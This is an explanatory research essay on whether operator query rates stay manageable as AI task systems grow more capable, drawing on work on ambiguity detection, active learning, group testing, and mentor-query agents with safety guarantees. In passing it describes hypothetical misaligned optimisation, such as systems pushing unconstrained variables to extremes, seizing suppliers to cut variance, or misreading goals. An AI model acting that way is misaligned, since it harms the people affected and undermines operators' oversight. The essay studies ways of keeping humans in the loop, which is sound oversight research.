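# Whether operator query rates stay manageable as task systems become more capable

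## What is an operator query, and why would a task system need one?

An operator query is a question that an AI system asks the people in charge of it, either because their instructions leave something open or because it needs their approval to continue. For example, a coding assistant might ask which of two databases to use. Many people who work on AI safety count on such queries as a protection, because if a system can ask when it isn't sure what people want, nobody has to write down everything they want in advance. A more capable system takes on bigger jobs and may notice more things in them that its instructions don't settle, so it could ask more questions than people can answer. It could also ask fewer if it gets better at working out what people meant, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

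A task system is an AI system that does jobs of limited scope and should stop when it completes each one. Its operators are the people who give it those jobs and answer its questions. The query rate is the number of queries per task, or per hour of the system's work. The query load is the operator time that queries take up, or the number of queries multiplied by the time each one needs.

### Jobs with an end

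The idea of a task system comes from writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could handle roughly the range of problems people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The alternative is an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first a "genie" and the second a "sovereign".

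It is hard to define a task so that a system stops once it has done enough. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which is ordered to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then, and 0 otherwise. The goal is limited in space, time and maximum score, but a broomstick that maximises its expected score will still keep pouring. Its estimate of the chance that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 100%, because its cameras might be faulty, and one more bucket always raises the estimate slightly. The broomstick would stop if its rule were "find a plan with at least a 95% chance of success, carry it out, and do no more". Even that rule allows a plan that floods the workshop, because the order covers only the cauldron.

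The first advantage Arbital lists for a genie over a sovereign is that it can consult its users before and during a job. A genie also needs only limited power, has a natural stopping point for each job, and has to grasp less of what humans value. Describing "cure cancer" safely is hard, but probably easier than describing everything people care about. Consulting users helps only if an ambiguous situation arises and the system recognises it as ambiguous.

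Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected task systems to need a "moderate" amount of human help. In a 2016 talk, published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she said that people would clarify what a goal like "cure cancer" means and help to evaluate plans, while the system did most of the intellectual work. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the amount would stay moderate. In the discussion under Arbital's page, he argued that needing a person for every medium- or long-term decision "will rapidly become impractical". He thought the problem would get worse when the people need AI systems to help them decide, because those systems need people too.

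### The tanks in the forest

The usual illustration of an ambiguity is a story in which the army trains a neural network to pick out photographs of tanks hiding among trees. The network does very well, even on photographs that the researchers had held back for testing, but fails completely on a fresh batch. The researchers eventually realise that they took all the tank pictures on a sunny day and all the empty-forest pictures on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

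This probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict each other on basic points. In the version Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told that year, which they called a "legend", the tanks are in sunshine. In others, the tanks are under cloud, or the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whose account appears in the post *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*. At a meeting in Los Angeles, he heard a talk about a network that could detect tanks, and he stood up to suggest that it had only learned to tell bright from dim. His account mentions no test of this suggestion. A 1960s project that may lie behind the talk seems to have processed its photographs in a way that removes overall brightness, so it's unclear whether its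 network could have made this mistake.

The problem is real even if the tank story isn't true. An ambiguity here is a point on which instructions and past examples fit two or more readings that call for different behaviour. "Contains a tank" and "is bright" both fit every photograph in the story's training set, but they give different answers for a photograph of a tank under cloud. Somebody has to say which reading the army wanted, because studying the training photographs for longer won't settle it.

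In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, made this a research problem called "inductive ambiguity identification". The aim was to find robust techniques for detecting such cases automatically and "querying the user only when necessary". In the paper's version of the tank story, which it wrongly attributes to the Dreyfuses, the Soviet tanks appear in sun and the American ones under cloud. The classifier should detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and query the user. The paper also gives an example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

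They mostly discuss how to spot an ambiguity and don't define "necessary". The tank legend shows why a definition would be useful. In most versions, the accidental difference between the two sets of photographs is the weather. In Blay Whitby's version, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints, the photographer shot the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network relied on the angle of the shadows. In Marvin Minsky's, a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. Real photographs from two separate days could easily differ in all of these ways and dozens more, and nobody wants a question about each difference.

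### Finding the edge of the wrong concept

Active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the system chooses which examples people should label, is an obvious source of methods. It works well for that purpose. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points in two groups. A model gets 70% of the remaining points right after learning from 30 randomly chosen labels, and 90% if the 30 labeled points are instead chosen close to its current dividing line, where it is least certain.

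Questions of this kind locate the edge of a concept, assuming the system already has the right one. The tank network instead needs help detecting that two different concepts fit its data. Asking about the edge of one concept can make this problem worse, as some made-up numbers will show.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, every empty-forest photograph scores 40 or less, and every tank photograph scores 70 or more. If a system considers only brightness and counts any picture at or above a cut-off as a tank, thirty whole-number cut-offs fit, from 41 to 70. To narrow them down, the system generates a plain grey image with a brightness of 55 and asks the operator whether it is a tank. The operator, who doesn't understand what the system is doing, says no, which rules out every cut-off up to 55. The system asks again at 63, 67 and 69, and the operator says no each time, which leaves only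 70. All four answers are true, but the system is now certain that "tank" means "brightness of at least 70".

Queries have also baffled people in practice. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people answer queries from a network that was learning to read handwriting. Many of the images the network generated contained no recognisable symbol, only meaningless hybrids of characters.

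The system's list could include one more candidate, "there is a tank in the picture". All thirty cut-offs classify a photograph of an empty forest on a bright day, with a brightness of 90, as a tank, but the new candidate doesn't. The system therefore asks the operator, and a single "no" rules out all thirty cut-offs. With only the brightness candidates, the system would never have asked about this photograph, because they all classify it the same way.

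The system's plausible hypotheses are the candidates that still fit all the evidence. Under the simplest rule for asking, the system acts if its plausible hypotheses agree about the case at hand. If they disagree, it asks the operator and drops any hypotheses the answer contradicts. Taylor's talk for MIRI illustrates this with eight labelled points on a plane, four of each kind, which several different boundaries separate equally well. A new point lands on one side of some boundaries and on the other side of the rest, so the system asks for its label. Taylor also describes a classifier whose training photographs of cats are all of house cats. People know that wild cats are cats too, but the classifier may not be able to learn this from the photographs, so it should report that a wild cat is an ambiguous case.

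Taylor and colleagues discuss this rule as part of "Knows What It Knows" learning, a framework that also limits the total number of questions under certain conditions. How well the rule works depends on its list of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues note that a system with a variable for "how much does light level matter?" would automatically become unsure about the right photographs, but they concede that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice. The rule also ignores how important a disagreement is: cut-offs at 60 and 61 disagree about a picture at 60, and this triggers a question just as the disagreement between tanks and sunshine does.

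### Questions about meaning and requests for permission

So far every query has been about what the operators meant. Systems now in use also stop to ask for permission. Anthropic's developer documentation for its AI model Claude separates the two. Claude asks for permission when it wants to use a tool that no rule or setting has already approved, for instance to run a command or delete a file. It asks a clarifying question when a task has several valid approaches and it needs more direction. It can ask one to four clarifying questions at a time, each multiple choice with two to four options.

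An operator might tell a system to clear out the old reports. "Does 'old' mean more than a year old, or replaced by a newer version?" is a question about meaning. "May I run this command, which deletes 212 files?" is a request for permission. The operator could approve the command without finding out that the system had misinterpreted "old." She might also catch the mistake by looking at the file names, but then the permission request would have cleared up the ambiguity by luck.

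Permission requests and questions about meaning also depend on different things. The number of permission requests depends on how many sensitive actions the system attempts and what the operators have already approved. Anthropic's documentation describes an "approve and remember" option, after which matching requests go through without a prompt. An operator can therefore cut permission requests sharply in an afternoon, so a fall in them is not by itself evidence that the system understands its instructions any better. The system can ask a question about meaning only if it recognises that there is something to ask and has a way to ask it. The helper agents that Claude can launch to do part of a job currently have no access to the clarifying-question tool.

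### What "manageable" requires

Queries are manageable only if operators have time to answer them, which depends on how long each answer takes as well as on the query rate. Ten questions an hour take five minutes of operator time if each takes thirty seconds to answer. If each needs twenty minutes of reading, they take 200 minutes, which is more than three people can do in an hour.

The answers also have to stay accurate. An operator who says yes to everything will get through any queue, but the system will treat each yes as information about what people want.

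Finally, a manageable set of queries has to cover the relevant ambiguities, meaning those whose resolution the operators would care about if they understood them. This requirement is the easiest to overlook because failing it produces no backlog and no complaints. A system that never asks anything, like the network in the tank legend, takes up no operator time and collects no wrong answers. The brightness-only system asked four questions, which would have taken the operator perhaps a minute. She answered them all correctly, but the system never asked whether anyone cared about sunshine.

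## Does a more capable system find more ambiguities?

A more capable system than the brightness-only one could represent many other features of a photograph, so it would have more possible misreadings to query the operator about. But it would probably also have background knowledge, such as what a tank is and that armies rarely buy devices to detect sunny weather, so it could rule out some of those misreadings without a query.

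### What pushes the number up

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers a system that learns what people value from labelled examples. The examples may cover every relevant dimension the programmers could think of and still leave out others, so the system has to find the gaps and ask about them. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second. The programmers have long since lost interest by the time it asks whether the people in its plans need brains. A richer model of the world contains more distinctions that the examples could leave out.

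Some of the ambiguities a more capable system finds will be distinctions nobody had thought of. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. On a simulated board with all the features people considered relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

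A system that plans better also changes more things. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them. Soares compares this to linear programming, where the maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region. His example is a 2001 proposal by Hibbard to build a system that recognises positive emotions in faces and voices and tries to produce as many as possible. The goal places no limits on the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling, so the highest counts come from huge numbers of tiny, easily made animatronic figures. A weak system that could only tell jokes would not change the size of whoever was smiling, so nobody would need to ask about size.

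*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of Russell's point. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

They illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. The recommender's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, to add made-up numbers, that these two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. As the recommender shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total could rise to 20, when all four stand at 5, and an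 operator who checked then would be very pleased. The total then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off if the attributes it omits can fall far enough and gains in other attributes cannot offset the loss indefinitely. In theory, the person can still come out ahead by revising the objective at regular intervals, but this requires continued human involvement.

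Russell wrote that optimisers "often" go to extremes, and there are reasons to doubt that they always do. The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a widget factory in which conventional methods make 10 widgets, efficient methods make 15, and dominating the world's widget industry makes 10,000. An AI told to make exactly 15 has no obvious reason to go beyond efficient production. This is encouraging for task systems, whose goals are limited. However, if random events disturb production and the AI loses points for the squared distance from 15, its expected loss includes the variance of its output. It can reduce that variance by building spare capacity and taking control of its suppliers, much as the broomstick adds an extra bucket.

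Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that a system will push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty gives a system reason to avoid drastic steps that might backfire. But a system that is cautious in pursuing its goal won't necessarily protect things the goal leaves out. A system that moves a company's files might keep five copies of everything as a precaution, including records the company was legally required to delete.

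### What pushes it down

A system that has a better model of people can resolve some ambiguities without querying its operator. Soares points out that if the model is good enough, the system may already have the data to work out that humans care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty is designing the system to use that data correctly.

A system can also infer people's preferences from its surroundings. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a method by Shah and colleagues that assumes people have already arranged the starting state to suit their preferences. If a company's archive is in strict date order, somebody probably put it that way, and the system can leave it so without asking. This helps only with things people have had a chance to arrange, so the system couldn't infer from the state of the archive whether they would object to a makeshift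 radio.

Many distinctions also don't affect what the system should do. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study planning when the system knows only upper and lower bounds on how much the user values each outcome. Their system chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most that plan could lose compared with the best available plan.

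Suppose plan A is worth between 6 and 10 to the operators, and plan B between 2 and 7. They could lose at most 1 by choosing A, if A turns out to be worth 6 and B 7, but could lose 8 by choosing B. If they accept a possible loss of 1, the system can choose A without asking. Otherwise, it could ask whether B is worth more than 6. If the answer is no, the system can choose A, even though it still doesn't know the exact value of either plan. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, this approach produced near-optimal plans without a precise specification of everything the user valued.

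*On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a stricter approach, in which the agent changes only the features its user has explicitly allowed and selects which of the others to ask about. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, the agent asks only when it can't find a plan whose side effects it already knows are safe. It then tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

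Greater capability could raise or lower the number of queries. A better planner can find more ways to do a job within its existing permissions, so it should need to ask fewer questions if the operator will accept any safe plan. But it will also find better plans that need new permissions, and an operator who wants the best plan will have to answer questions about them.

### Counting the questions

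A simple model shows how these forces combine. Suppose a system represents M yes/no features of the world that its work could alter, such as whether a file keeps its creation date. Each feature matters to the operators with probability p, independently of the others. The system knows p, but not which features matter. Its uncertainty about one feature is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

H(p) is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5, as in a fair coin toss, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, because the system could guess "doesn't matter" and be right 99 times in 100.

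The features are independent, so the total uncertainty is M·H(p) bits. An error-free yes/no answer removes at most one bit on average, so finding out exactly which features matter takes at least M·H(p) answers on average. With 100 features and p = 0.1, about 10 features matter and the bound is 47 answers. The table shows what happens as M grows, under three assumptions about how many of the new features matter.

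| Features (M) | Bound if about 10 always matter | Bound if 10, then 100, then 1,000 matter | Bound if one in ten always matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 114 | 808 | 4,690 |
| 1,000,000 | 181 | 11,408 | 468,996 |

At thirty seconds each, 181 answers take an hour and a half, and 11,408 take about 95 hours. The number of answers in the bottom right corner would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

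When only about ten features matter, the bound grows slowly with the total number of features, M. If each question halves the remaining candidates, a tenfold increase in M adds about 3.3 questions for each feature that matters, or about 33 for all ten. When the share of features that matter stays fixed, the bound grows in direct proportion to M.

A capable system could do better than using a single p for every feature. If each feature has its own probability, the total uncertainty is the sum of the separate H values. Suppose a system with 10,000 features can rule out all but 100 of them, and gives each of those a 10% chance of mattering. The bound falls from 114 to 47, the same as for a system that represents only 100 features. If the system instead gives ten of the 100 a 90% chance each and the other ninety a chance of 1 in 90 each, the bound falls to about 13, although the expected number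 of relevant features is still ten.

So a richer world model adds terms to the sum, while a better understanding of the operators makes each term smaller. The second effect can easily outweigh the first if the probabilities are right, but getting them right may require knowing a lot about what people value.

### Asking about many things at once

To get near these bounds, a system needs to ask questions that it expects to be answered "yes" about half the time. If p is 0.001, the answer to "does this feature matter?" is nearly always "no" and removes only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty. A system that can ask about only one feature at a time may need all 10,000 questions, even though the bound is 114.

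The US army had a similar problem in the 1940s when screening conscripts for syphilis. It had an accurate blood test, but the disease was rare, so almost every test came back negative. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. If the result is negative, the whole pool is cleared. If it is positive, each man in the pool is tested individually. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, show that with the best pool size, the worst case is 2√(nk) tests for n men of whom k are infected. For 10,000 men and ten infections, this is about 632 tests instead of 10,000.

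Repeated halving does better still. The tester takes a pool that contains an infection, tests half of it, and keeps a half that must contain one. This narrows ten thousand men to one infected man in at most 14 tests. Finding all ten infections, with a check after each one for any that remain, takes at most 151 tests. For a million men it takes at most 211. The tester doesn't need to know how many infections there are, so a system that could use this method would benefit from operators having few concerns even if it didn't know in advance that they had few.

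The equivalent question for an operator is "does anything in this group matter to you?" The laboratory can test a mixture of blood from thirty men about as easily as a sample from one, but an operator asked about 5,000 unrelated features has to read the whole list. Halving reduces the number of questions, but it hardly reduces the query load if each question takes hours to answer.

The operator can answer a question about a whole group of features quickly if she understands the description of the group. "Do you care about anything to do with how these files look on screen?" covers icons, colours, sort order and perhaps a thousand other features, and she can say no without listing them. The description also has to bring the important features to mind. She might say that none of the metadata matters, then discover a month later that "metadata" included the creation dates her auditors need.

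Limiting the size of a group greatly increases the number of questions needed. Aldridge and colleagues note that if a test can hold at most k items, it takes at least n/k tests to include all n items once. If an operator can consider 20 unrelated features at a time, 10,000 features need at least 500 questions and a million need at least 50,000, even if only ten of them matter. The number of questions again grows in proportion to M. The slow growth in the table's first column is possible only if groups can grow with the system's model and questions about them stay easy to answer.

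A request to approve a whole plan is also a group question, since it covers everything the plan would change. If p is 0.001 and the plan changes 200 features, there is an 82% chance that none of them matters and a single approval settles all of them. If the plan changes all 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. The system can then be almost certain that the plan touches something important, so it would learn almost nothing by asking. Russell's point is a problem here because a single approval can settle less as an optimiser disturbs more variables.

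### How far the assumptions hold

People's concerns are not independent, which often reduces the number of queries a system needs. A better world model may split one feature into many. A simple system might represent "customer data stays private" as one feature, where a more capable one represents a thousand ways for the data to leak. The operator can settle all thousand by saying that the data must stay private. This works even though the case looks like the table's worst column, since every one of those features matters and the share of relevant features doesn't fall as the model grows.

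Group testing has a version of this for diseases that spread through households. Suppose 10,000 features fall into 100 topics of 100 features each, and ten features matter, five in each of two topics. By the formula Aldridge and colleagues give, a system needs at least 65 answers if it knows about this structure, and at least 111 if it knows only that ten features matter.

Features can also matter only in combination, which is a harder problem. An operator may not mind losing the backup of a file, because she has the original, and may not mind losing the original, because she has the backup. If the system asks whether she would mind losing each one separately, she truthfully says "no" twice, and it deletes both. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 features, too many to ask about one at a time. In principle, group questions still work. Aldridge and colleagues describe the similar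 task of finding which chemicals react by mixing many at once, and their formula gives roughly 220 tests, plus a smaller correction, to find ten reacting pairs among 50 million. But it would be much harder for an operator to say whether she would mind losing any combination of 5,000 things.

The bounds also assume that every answer is correct. If an operator gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, each answer removes at most about 0.53 bits of uncertainty, and the bound of 114 rises to about 215. Errors affect halving more than this suggests, because one wrong "no" near the start can discard thousands of features that the system won't ask about again. Repeating questions helps with random errors, but much less with misunderstandings, which the operator is likely to repeat, or with carelessness that gets worse as the number of questions grows.

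### Complex and fragile values

The most favourable numbers depend on operators caring about only a small share of the features. If p is above roughly 0.38 and the features are independent, group questions offer no advantage, and the best method is to ask about each feature in turn.

Soares relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky's "fragility of value" thesis, which seems to count against sparsity. According to the thesis, human values are complex, meaning that nobody can derive all of them from a simple principle. They are also fragile, meaning that getting a single dimension wrong, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly everything worthwhile about an outcome. Soares assumes the thesis without arguing for it.

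What people value can be complex and still involve only a small fraction of the features a system represents. If people have a thousand separate concerns and the system represents a million features, only 0.1% of the features matter. The table then gives a bound of 11,408 answers, or about 95 hours of an operator's time. This is far too much for one job, but one job shouldn't involve every human concern. A system that files invoices can avoid affecting most of what people value, as long as its plans are limited. The thesis is much more worrying for a system that rearranges large parts of the world.

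If values are fragile, leaving questions out is harder to justify. The system described earlier ruled out 9,900 of its 10,000 features. If it was slightly overconfident, and each of those features actually had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mattering, the chance that at least one matters is 63%. Missing one concern out of ten or eleven might be tolerable if values are robust, but if they are fragile it could ruin the outcome, and the system would have to check the 9,900 features after all. That would take 9,900 more answers if it asked about them one at a time, but could take as few as 15 on average with ideal group questions.

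## Can a system's questions be guaranteed to become rare, and would that be a good sign?

Computer scientists have proved several theorems about learners that ask for help when unsure. Under the right conditions, the learner avoids serious mistakes, and its questions either stop after a fixed number or take up a shrinking share of its decisions. These guarantees would appeal to operators, but they assume a lot about what the learner knows at the start, and the number of questions they allow can be enormous.

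### When the truth is on the list

The simplest guarantee comes from "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner asks whenever its plausible hypotheses give different answers. In her talk for MIRI, Taylor describes it as a game. Someone first picks a true model from the learner's list of hypotheses. Examples then arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner either gives an answer or declares the example ambiguous and sees its label. The learner loses if even one answer is too far off, and it tries to avoid losing without declaring too many examples ambiguous.

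If the list has a finite number N of hypotheses, including the true one, and the labels contain no errors, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions. It asks only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so each label rules out at least one of them. It also never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the true one is always among them.

N − 1 can be a lot of questions. Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 doors in a building has an alarm, and a robot asks before opening any door that might be the alarmed one. It starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one per door. If its route takes it to the alarmed door last, it asks 999 questions, each ruling out one door. If it could ask about groups of doors, it could find the alarmed one in at most ten questions by repeated halving, but a KWIK learner has to deal with whichever example comes next.

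The bound is useless for a long, unstructured list. A system that considers every combination of 100 yes/no features has about 10^30 hypotheses. If the list has more structure, the system can need far fewer questions, even when the list is infinite. Suppose a system must work out the cost of baskets of apples, pears and plums, and each fruit has a fixed price. There are infinitely many possible price lists, but the costs of three suitably different baskets reveal all three prices, so the system needs only three questions. With n kinds of fruit, it needs n. However, Taylor and colleagues report that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple classes of hypotheses, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions.

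If the shop also gives discounts on certain combinations of fruit, no fixed price list is correct and the guarantee no longer holds. Szita and Szepesvári proposed an "agnostic" version of KWIK in 2011 that can handle some cases where none of the candidate hypotheses is correct. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the hypotheses are linear. If each extra dimension doubled the number of questions, ten dimensions would take about a thousand questions and thirty about a billion.

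It would be nice to avoid this cost by making sure the truth is on the list. Taylor doubted that this is possible for a system that has to deal with the real world, because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". In the MIRI talk she suggested a weaker requirement, which she called a "grain of truth". Let f be a complete way of labelling every possible example. The system gives f a probability Q(f) before it sees any evidence, while a better-informed observer would give it P(f). The requirement is that, for every f,

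Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

If k is 1,000, the system gives every possibility at least a thousandth of the probability that P gives it. This is a fairly mild handicap, because a system that predicts labels using Q accumulates at most log2 k (about ten) more bits of surprise than one that uses P, no matter how many labels it sees. Taylor said that initial results were promising for some settings, but she had not finished the work.

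The requirement still fails if the system leaves out a possibility. The brightness-only system from the tank example gives zero probability to "there is a tank in the picture", so no value of k is large enough.

### Pessimism and a mentor

Unlike a KWIK learner, which only labels things, an agent that acts in the world can do something it can't undo, and it may not get a second attempt.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that collects rewards in a world that never resets. The agent can hand any decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The world can be almost arbitrarily complicated, as long as it matches one of the agent's world-models. The agent may have infinitely many of these, each with some probability of being true.

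At each step, the agent takes its most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It prefers the plan whose worst predicted result across these models is best. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would beat the preferred plan's worst case by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor decide. It also does so if every plan has a worst case of zero.

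Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking tends to zero. They don't have a bound on how long this takes, and a probability that tends to zero can still produce very different numbers of questions. If the probability of asking at step t is 1/t, the agent asks about 14 questions in its first million steps. If it is 1/√t, the agent asks about 2,000, and if it is 1/ln t, about 79,000. In all three cases the agent keeps asking questions indefinitely, at a falling rate.

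The more unusual safety guarantee covers any event that has never happened, such as the destruction of a company's only backup. The agent's world-models include one that makes the same predictions as the true model until the backup is destroyed, then predicts zero reward from that point on. While the backup survives, no experience can favour the true model over this one. An agent pessimistic enough to keep considering this model will assign a worst case of zero reward to any plan that destroys the backup, so it will do something else or ask the mentor.

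The theorem requires the agent's models to be rich enough to recognise the event. The chance that the agent ever causes the event without a precedent is then at most

(1 − β)/(c·w)

where β is the share of its beliefs that the agent covers, w is the initial probability of the true world-model, and c is the initial probability of the gloomy copy divided by w.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1/100 and w is 1/1,000. To keep the risk below 1%, β has to be 99.99999%. If the agent spreads its beliefs over many more world-models and w falls to one in a million, β has to be 99.99999999%. So an agent with more hypotheses has to be more pessimistic to be equally safe. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while would raise w before the agent takes over. But operators would then do a lot of the work at the start.

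*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, 2022) drops the rewards and describes an agent that only tries to behave as a particular person would. For each action, the agent takes the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person gives, and it asks with whatever probability is left over. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that she would archive a file and a 30% chance that she would delete it, while another gives 40% and 60%. The agent archives with probability 40%, deletes with probability 30%, and asks the remaining 30% of the time. It asks less as its models come to agree. Events that would be unlikely with the person in charge stay fairly unlikely with the imitator in charge. This guarantee also requires the correct model of the person to be in the agent's set, and it weakens as that model's initial probability falls.

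*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a successor to the pessimistic agent that does come with a rate at which its queries become rare. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects from its best plan drops to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random to learn from what the mentor does.

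Over the agent's whole lifetime, the expected number of steps it hands over for safety is at most

(L/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w)

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how heavily the agent weights the future. The bound looks excellent for large sets of hypotheses, because reducing w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

However, L may have to be huge. To guarantee that the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does, L must be at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles both L and the bound. If γ is 0.99, w is one in a million, and K + C is only 20 bits (less than three characters of text), the bound is about 1.4 billion steps. The true number could be far lower, but a fixed limit this large gives operators little assurance.

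The random handovers are also frequent. Ebtekar and Cohen show that, over T steps, the number of steps they take up grows in proportion to T^(2/3) log T, so their share of all steps shrinks toward zero. With their schedule and γ = 0.99, the agent at step one million acts for about 100 steps between random handovers, and each handover lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is still in control 70% of the time. By step one trillion, this falls to about 4%.

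### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Keeping track of probabilities for every possible world is impractical, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does without it. The paper considers an agent that meets a new situation every round and either acts or asks a mentor. The agent tries to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, in all rounds. It never observes how risky its actions were and learns only from the mentor's answers.

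The agent relies on "local generalization" to apply what it learns in one situation to another. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's questions become rare, in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. In their construction, roughly, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into, say, 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. With suitable constants, about one wrong choice in 40,000 causes a catastrophe.

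If the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices and has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe. With only 10,000 questions, it could instead ask once in each section. But in the proof, an adversary can choose the number of sections after learning how the agent's question budget grows, so there can always be more sections than questions.

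The agent can escape this trap if the mentor's behaviour isn't arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a policy from a class the agent knows, and that this class has finite dimension. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If they use this measure, they also need the situations to be somewhat random. Their agent gives each policy a weight, lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor, and follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

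With this rule, both the total chance of doing worse than the mentor and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect which situations come next, including ones they can never leave. The agent must also earn rewards as well as stay out of trouble. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The exponent is always below 1 but approaches 1 as n increases. The table shows the consequences if the bound's other factors all equal 1.

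| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of the first million rounds with a question | Rounds before the average share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is "only barely sublinear in T when n is large". The agent starts with no knowledge, so it needs an enormous number of questions to cover a space with many dimensions. They expect that giving the agent examples at the start could improve the bound significantly. The bound is also for the worst case, and real situations may vary in far fewer ways than their descriptions allow.

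Still, the table gives reason to doubt that capability alone will make questions rare. If a more capable system represents more features, and treats each as another way for situations to differ, more of its situations will look unfamiliar. To ask less often, it has to recognise when two situations are alike in the ways that matter, even if they differ in many others. The proofs assume the agent has this ability, since it can measure the relevant distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

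In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) note that a capable mentor can be "costly or impractical at scale", so they remove the mentor and give the agent the option of doing nothing. The query rate is therefore zero from the start. The agent learns only where it can be sure that a mistake won't be disastrous. If every input is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to explore, and its average losses can't be guaranteed to shrink.

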